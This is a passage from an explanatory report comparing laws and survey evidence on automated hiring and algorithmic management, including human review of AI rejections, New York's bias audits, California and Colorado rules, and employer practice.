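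A courier in Berlin can't simply rely on the Directive against a private platform, because under EU law directives bind states, not companies. She can still use Article 22, but its scope is narrower. The Commission can take governments to court if they miss the deadline for implementing a directive. Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers, but that money doesn't go to workers. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, also reports that unions fear some countries will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour laws.

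On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

### The Quality Jobs Act

The Platform Work Directive doesn't cover warehouse pickers, call-centre workers and other ordinary employees, even if similar software manages them. The European Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act could close that gap. In July, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) listed algorithmic management as one of five areas for action. The stated aim was to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred", a term that could mean a right to human review or something much weaker.

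The Commission still hadn't published the proposal on 1 December 2026, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters, according to the European Federation of Building and Woodworkers. The commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped it would be adopted in early December. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that over the summer the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several.

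Members of the European Parliament want human oversight of every decision that algorithmic management systems take or support, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of 'algorithmic management' systems*. Under their proposal, workers could request an explanation of a decision, and a review if they thought it had infringed their rights. The Parliament adopted its recommendations in December 2025 in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*. The Commission promised to respond with a legislative act, subject to consultation, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*.

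Pape reports that BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness, while the European Trade Union Confederation wants rules based on a "human in control" principle. The European Parliament and member states would have to agree to any proposal, and if it is a directive, member states would then need time to pass national laws. The progress of the Platform Work Directive suggests that employees could wait years for new rules.

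### New York's audits

American workers depend on a patchwork of laws. The Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions* notes that federal labour law doesn't clearly require employers to bargain over algorithmic management, and that people classified as contractors lose many protections. Applicants can sue for discrimination. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, and in 2024 a federal judge let his case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers. A lawsuit can bring compensation years later, but nobody has to re-examine the application in the meantime.

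New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-known attempt to regulate hiring software directly. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

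The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software passes 200 of 500 men (40%) and 150 of 500 women (30%), the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The employer must publish that ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can keep using the tool unless another law prohibits it. The audit doesn't measure how many of the rejected women were qualified, and it doesn't cover age or disability.

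Employers must explain in the notice how candidates can request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but under the city's rules they don't have to provide an alternative process. An employer can therefore refuse an applicant who asks for a human to assess her, unless disability law entitles her to an accommodation. New York requires the safeguard that job seekers valued least of those in the 2026 conjoint experiment.

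Compliance seems to be poor, though it is hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if an employer's software substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Employers judge this for themselves, so one that decides its recruiters have enough discretion can publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether it is right.

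The city hasn't checked compliance closely either. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received very few, perhaps because candidates who never get a notice don't know there is anything to complain about.

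### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 law on AI came much closer to a right to human review. If an AI system contributed substantially to an adverse decision, the employer would have had to give the applicant the main reasons, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. But the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 it reportedly replaced the law with a narrower one. The replacement appears to keep some right to human review, starting on 1 January 2027.

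From 1 January 2027, larger businesses must comply with the automated decision-making rules in California's privacy regulations. These rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. As in Europe, the reviewer's role must be more than nominal, so they must know how to interpret the output, consider it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

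Businesses must notify people before using such technology and let them opt out, with broad exceptions. An employer can refuse opt-outs if it lets people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. In hiring, it can also refuse them if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant rejected by a tool that meets those conditions may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal. She would have to rely on the employer's account of how well the tool works, at least at first.

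California's No Robo Bosses Act would have given employees stronger protection by barring employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025.

### Who can invoke what

In the table, "human decision" means that a person must make the original decision, and "audit" means a bias audit. The GDPR and UK entries cover decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects.

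| Law | Notice | Explanation | Human decision | Appeal | Opt-out | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 and related articles | Yes | Yes | Yes, with three exceptions | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | No | No |
| UK, since February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Only for some decisions using sensitive data | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | No, only oversight of the system | No | No | No |
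| Platform Work Directive, where in national law | Yes | Yes | Yes, for suspension, dismissal and similar | Yes | No | No, platforms evaluate their own systems |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | No | No | No | Can ask, but employer can refuse | Yes |
| Colorado, 2024 law as passed | Yes | Yes, after an adverse decision | No | Yes, by a human if feasible | No | No |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, on request | No | Only if the employer offers it instead of an opt-out | Yes, with broad exceptions | No |

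## How do employers' systems compare with what workers want?

Most employers say a person makes the final decision, which is what job seekers valued most in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But many employers that use AI in hiring also let software reject applicants before anyone has read their files. Few figures exist on how often employers offer an appeal, and there seem to be none on opt-outs.

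### How many employers use these systems?

SHRM, a US association of human resources professionals, surveyed people in the field in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of those surveyed, 39% said their HR function used AI, and another 7% planned to start in 2026. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%.

SHRM's 2025 research put the share of organisations using AI in HR at 43%, up from 26% in 2024, according to the careers site hrdegree.pages.dev. The fall from 43% to 39% could come from a slightly different mix of employers, so it doesn't show that employers are giving up on AI. In the 2025 research, use ranged from 58% of publicly traded companies to 19% of federal government employers.

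The share of applicants who encounter such software is probably higher than the share of employers who use it. In SHRM's latest survey, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. For example, if 90 small employers receive 50 applications each, 10 large ones receive 5,000 each, and only the large ones use AI, then the 10% of employers using AI receive about 92% of the applications.

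A Flash Eurobarometer published in October 2026 found that 42% of small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies in Europe used AI or algorithmic management. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that, of the companies already using these tools, 36% used them to monitor performance and productivity and 47% for customer service. Performance monitoring would then cover about 15% of all the companies. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) gives the same figures as shares of all the companies interviewed, but 47% can't use the tools for customer service if only 42% use them at all.

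The OECD's survey of managers found much wider use of algorithmic management than the Eurobarometer did, with rates from 40% in Japan to 90% in the United States. Far fewer managers reported tools that reward or sanction performance. The OECD survey counted simple software that a small firm might not think of as algorithmic management, and the Eurobarometer left out the largest companies.

Workers report less algorithmic management than managers do. In a survey of more than 70,000 people in 2024 and 2025, about a quarter of EU workers said digital systems automatically allocate their tasks or assess their performance, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. The gap may arise because a firm counts as a user even if its software manages only one team, and because some workers may not know that software is assessing them.

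### How often does software reject people unseen?

Two surveys seem to contradict each other on how many employers let AI reject applicants without human review. In one, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't do this. In the other, 65% of employers said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person sees them.

The 65% comes from *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, MyPerfectResume's March 2026 survey of 1,000 US human resources employees. MyPerfectResume sells a résumé builder, so it benefits if job seekers worry about hiring software. The 65% counts everyone who said AI rejects at least 1% of applicants, including those at employers whose software turns away very few people. Another 5% said AI rejects nobody.

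Since only 73% of respondents used AI in hiring decisions, the 65% appears to be a share of all respondents. If so, about nine in ten of those who used AI let the software reject someone, and the conflict with the 80% is larger than it looks.

The 80% is harder to trace. The University of Washington quotes it from Kyra Wilson, the lead researcher on the study of biased recommendations, but doesn't name the survey. It may come from an October 2024 ResumeBuilder survey of 948 US business leaders, though this is a guess. According to *Majority of companies are having AI reject candidates without human oversight*, 21% of companies let AI reject candidates at all stages of hiring, so 79% didn't. But half of all the companies let AI reject people at the résumé stage, and only 29% kept human oversight of every rejection, according to NYSSCPA's *Majority of Firms to Adopt AI in Their Hiring Processes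 in 2025* (2024). If the 80% came from this survey, it includes many companies that let AI reject résumés no person had read.

A 2025 survey of nearly 1,400 full-time workers, covered in HR Tech Feed's *Survey*, gave similar results.

| Company policy on rejections | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI may reject at any stage | 21% | 35% |
| AI may reject only at the first screening | 50% | 39% |
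| A human oversees every rejection | 29% | 26% |

The companies in the 2024 survey expected to become more cautious in 2025. Sixteen percent said they would let AI reject candidates at all stages, and 35% said they would keep human oversight of rejections. The 2025 survey shows no sign of this change, although different people answered it.

Even within one survey, the answer can depend on how the question is worded. In the 2025 survey, 71% said they retain human oversight, according to HR Dive, although this figure may cover only companies that use AI in interviews. But about three quarters let AI reject candidates without human review. A company can truthfully say both if a recruiter oversees the process but doesn't read the rejected candidates' applications.

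The word "reject" is just as ambiguous. Mike Bradshaw of the software company Pinpoint told SHRM that many recruiters automate rejection emails based on simple criteria such as location or experience, and that AI which makes independent, nuanced hiring decisions is still uncommon. Respondents may disagree about whether such an email is a rejection by AI or the result of a rule that a person wrote. The UK regulator takes the second view of fixed eligibility rules.

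MyPerfectResume calls its sample nationally representative, but 73% of its respondents used AI in hiring decisions, compared with 27% who used AI for recruiting in SHRM's survey three months earlier. AI use can't have spread that fast, so either the two surveys reached very different employers or their respondents had different ideas of what counts as AI. Either way, the 65% is a poor estimate for US employers in general.

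Most companies that use AI in hiring probably let software reject at least some applicants without a person seeing their applications. The share was above 70% in both the 2024 and 2025 surveys, though neither gives a precise figure for employers as a whole. The UK regulator found that many employers don't realise their decisions are solely automated, so they may under-report the practice, at least when the question uses legal terms.

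The number of applicants affected is even less certain. The MyPerfectResume brackets imply that AI rejects an average of between 23% and 47% of applicants at employers where it rejects anyone. This average counts each employer equally, although a single large company could reject more people than hundreds of small ones.

In the Eurobarometer, about 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. These figures don't settle the question, because they cover customer service and logistics as well as staff. A company could also say that people decide whom to hire without mentioning the applicants its software had already removed.

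Some managers also let AI make layoff decisions by itself. Of 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees, 59% used AI to help decide whom to lay off, according to Kelly Education. *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* reports that 43% had let AI make such a decision by itself at least occasionally. It also reports that 91% would override a recommendation they disagreed with, though they could do so only if they reviewed it. Managers who were very confident in AI's layoff decisions were the most likely to let it decide unsupervised (80%, compared with 3% of those with no confidence).

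In Fuller and colleagues' 2021 survey, 88% of executives agreed that hiring software screens out qualified candidates. That survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates ChatGPT and measured whether executives thought good applicants were being lost, not whether a person had looked at them. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 47% of respondents said AI may have filtered out candidates they would have advanced.

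### What happens when outsiders test the software?

Testing the software avoids relying on what employers choose to say about it. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February. It created ten identical job listings and ten candidates with identical CVs, and each candidate applied for one job. It then sent all ten candidates to a single listing, and repeated the test with a different profession.

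Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. An explanation wouldn't help someone rejected for this reason, because there is nothing in her CV to improve, and the same CV might score higher if she applied again.

Both platforms also scored CVs written by ChatGPT higher than ones written by people, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of companies and universities. Privacy International had generated them from the job description, so the software may have just rewarded matching phrases. Either way, applicants who know this trick have an advantage. The chief people officer at Greenhouse raised a similar worry with Burleigh, that AI hiring could widen the gap between people who have been coached on these tools and people who haven't.

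The platforms explained little or nothing about how they calculated scores, and they presented the algorithm's assessment as the default. This matters because, as Wilson and colleagues found, reviewers tend to follow recommendations when candidates are closely matched. The tests cover only two products, though, and don't show how much weight real recruiters give the scores.

Pay is a particular concern in software that manages existing employees. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* describes an audit of 500 companies that sell AI for labour management. The auditors judged that 20 of them sold products with a high risk of leading to what they call surveillance pay, in which software uses detailed data about workers to set their wages. Sixteen of the 20 linked their products directly to payroll or HR systems.

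These products often adjusted pay with little or no human review. Most did not show workers the data or logic behind the calculation, and few, if any, gave them a way to contest it. The brief describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost the drivers a bonus. A supervisor who watched the footage could easily have corrected the error.

The audit doesn't show that 4% of employers use such systems, or that most management software has no appeals process. The auditors picked the 20 vendors because they looked risky, and one vendor may have thousands of customers or hardly any. An employer could also handle appeals outside the software.

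### Preferences and practice side by side

The table compares the preferences measured in earlier experiments with the best available figures on what employers do. Unless noted, the middle column shows how much a feature raised the chance that job seekers chose a hiring system in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

| Feature | Measured preference | Measured deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Final human decision | +27 points | 90% of smaller EU companies say people decide (EUbusiness) |
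| Human review of every rejection | No direct measure; students rated review of rejections 0.48 points fairer (on a five-point scale) than review of acceptances | 26% of companies (HR Tech Feed), 29% a year earlier (NYSSCPA) |
| Appeal | +16 points | No data for hiring; 12% to 18% of surveyed US union members report a contractual right to dispute decisions based on monitoring data |
| Opt-out | +13 points | No data |
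| Explanation | +13 points | No survey data; little or none on two platforms (Privacy International) |
| Independent bias audit | +7 points | No general data; student investigators found 18 audit reports from 391 New York employers |
| Consultation before introduction | No direct measure; forms of employee voice were worth 3% to 5% of wages in one US study | No data; 23% of surveyed US union members report a contractual right to notice of new monitoring tools |

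The clearest gap is between the first two rows. Most companies say people make the decisions, but only about a quarter of those in the hiring surveys have a person look at every rejection. The Philadelphia students cared whether a person reviewed rejections. Wang and colleagues' job seekers hardly seemed to mind whether the human saw everyone, which an employer could cite to defend partial review, but they had a less clear description of the review than the students did.

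The audit figures are especially hard to interpret. The New York count would miss any employer that audited its software privately. In the layoff survey, 58% of managers couldn't confirm that their company had tested its AI tool for bias, but a manager may not know what another department has done.

The evidence on consultation is mostly descriptive. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3% of those surveyed in British telecoms and finance call centres said their employer recorded their voice constantly, typically with software that analyses emotion. Union representatives said the resulting scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. Employers often consulted the representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, and the representatives had little say over its use in pay or discipline. Workers felt less negative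 about the tools where they could challenge scores and managers could correct mistakes. An appeals process may therefore benefit employers too, especially if they need employees to trust the scores.

### What employers gain from automation

Employers have good reasons to automate the first stages of hiring. Some postings attract hundreds or thousands of applications (*Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High Stakes Decisions*), and AI helps applicants write more of them. In Hirevue's *2026 AI in Hiring Report*, 71% of candidates used AI to write résumés. This makes it harder to tell good candidates from the rest, though Hirevue sells interview software and so gains if employers lose faith in résumés.

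Recruiters who screen applications without software do not always read them carefully. A recruiter with 1,000 applications and one afternoon might skim them, or stop after the first 200. Software at least scores everyone, and it did better than recruiters at some tasks in the experiments on real hiring. Having people review every rejection can also introduce new mistakes.

Employers' own evidence is less impressive. In SHRM's survey, 87% of HR professionals who answered said AI had improved their efficiency, but half saw no improvement in their decisions. Most organisations (56%) don't formally measure whether their AI investments succeed. Many employers also share workers' doubts, since 49% of companies in the Eurobarometer didn't trust AI or automated systems for decisions about staff.

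### Why review of rejections is rare

A wrongful rejection usually harms the employer much less than the applicant. In the earlier example, the software wrongly rejects 60 of 300 qualified applicants, which still leaves the employer 240 to choose from. If the employer spends 25 hours on review and restores 30 of those rejected, it has 270.

Suppose the employer has ten vacancies and can identify the ten best candidates, and the software's mistakes fall at random among qualified applicants. The average hire would be at about the 97.7th percentile of qualified applicants with 240 candidates, and at about the 98.0th with 270. Few employers would pay for 25 hours of work for such a small improvement.

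Employers have much more reason to read every application when good applicants are scarce. A hospital that gets three qualified applicants for a specialist post, for example, can't easily replace one it wrongly rejects. Human review is therefore probably most common where applicants already have other options, and least common where hundreds of people compete for a job they badly need.

If the number of jobs is fixed, review also helps applicants as a group less than it seems to, because an applicant who is reinstated after review and gets the job takes it from someone else. Review improves the match between people and jobs and treats applicants more fairly, but it doesn't create jobs. This weakens the economic case for reviewing everyone, though a qualified applicant whom the software rejected still has reason to want a review.

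Applicants can't do much to demand better treatment. Someone who refuses an AI interview gives up a chance of a job, while the employer usually has plenty of other candidates. Employers also probably don't hear from many of the applicants who leave. In the 2025 survey, only 4% of companies said candidates had given negative feedback about AI in interviews, whereas 38% of US candidates in the Greenhouse survey said they had withdrawn because of an AI interview, though the two surveys covered different people.

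Applying elsewhere helps less if other employers use the same software. A study of the Pymetrics platform, which uses online games to screen applicants, covered 4 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, according to eWeek's *Stanford Study*. Stanford University (2026) reports that applicants were more likely to be rejected everywhere they applied than if the companies had decided independently. For example, if four employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about 6% of people who apply to all four are rejected by all of them. That share rises to 50% if the employers use identical scores and pass marks.

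The Pymetrics data predate 2023, so they don't show how current tools behave. Shared models could make the same problem worse, though scores as inconsistent as those in Privacy International's tests would reduce it somewhat. Human review at even one of the four employers would give the applicant a second opinion.

Applicants also can't see most of the safeguards they say they want. In an April 2026 survey of 1,066 US job seekers by Enhancv, a résumé company, half had been rejected at least once in the past year without hearing from a person. Applicants can't tell whether a recruiter read every file or only approved the software's list. Employers therefore get little credit for paying for proper review, and they can save money by skipping it without losing applicants.

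In the field experiment on AI matching, telling job seekers that AI was used put them off, so an employer that discloses this alone may lose applicants to less open competitors. A notice requirement for all employers would remove that disadvantage, as long as regulators enforced it.

The law also gives employers a reason to say that humans decide, because European and British duties to offer a review depend largely on whether the decision was solely automated. In the American lawsuit over its screening tools, Workday has argued that the tools don't make final hiring decisions (DeRose, 2026). An employer can make the same argument when a recruiter sees only the applicants the software ranked highest. This is another reason to be cautious about surveys in which companies describe their own human oversight.

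Legal incentives can't fully explain why safeguards are missing, because many employers don't know the rules. In US states that regulate AI in employment, 57% of the HR professionals SHRM surveyed were unaware of those rules, and only 12% said they had introduced policies and practices to comply. Some safeguards may therefore be missing because nobody at the company has thought about them, rather than because of cost or legal strategy.
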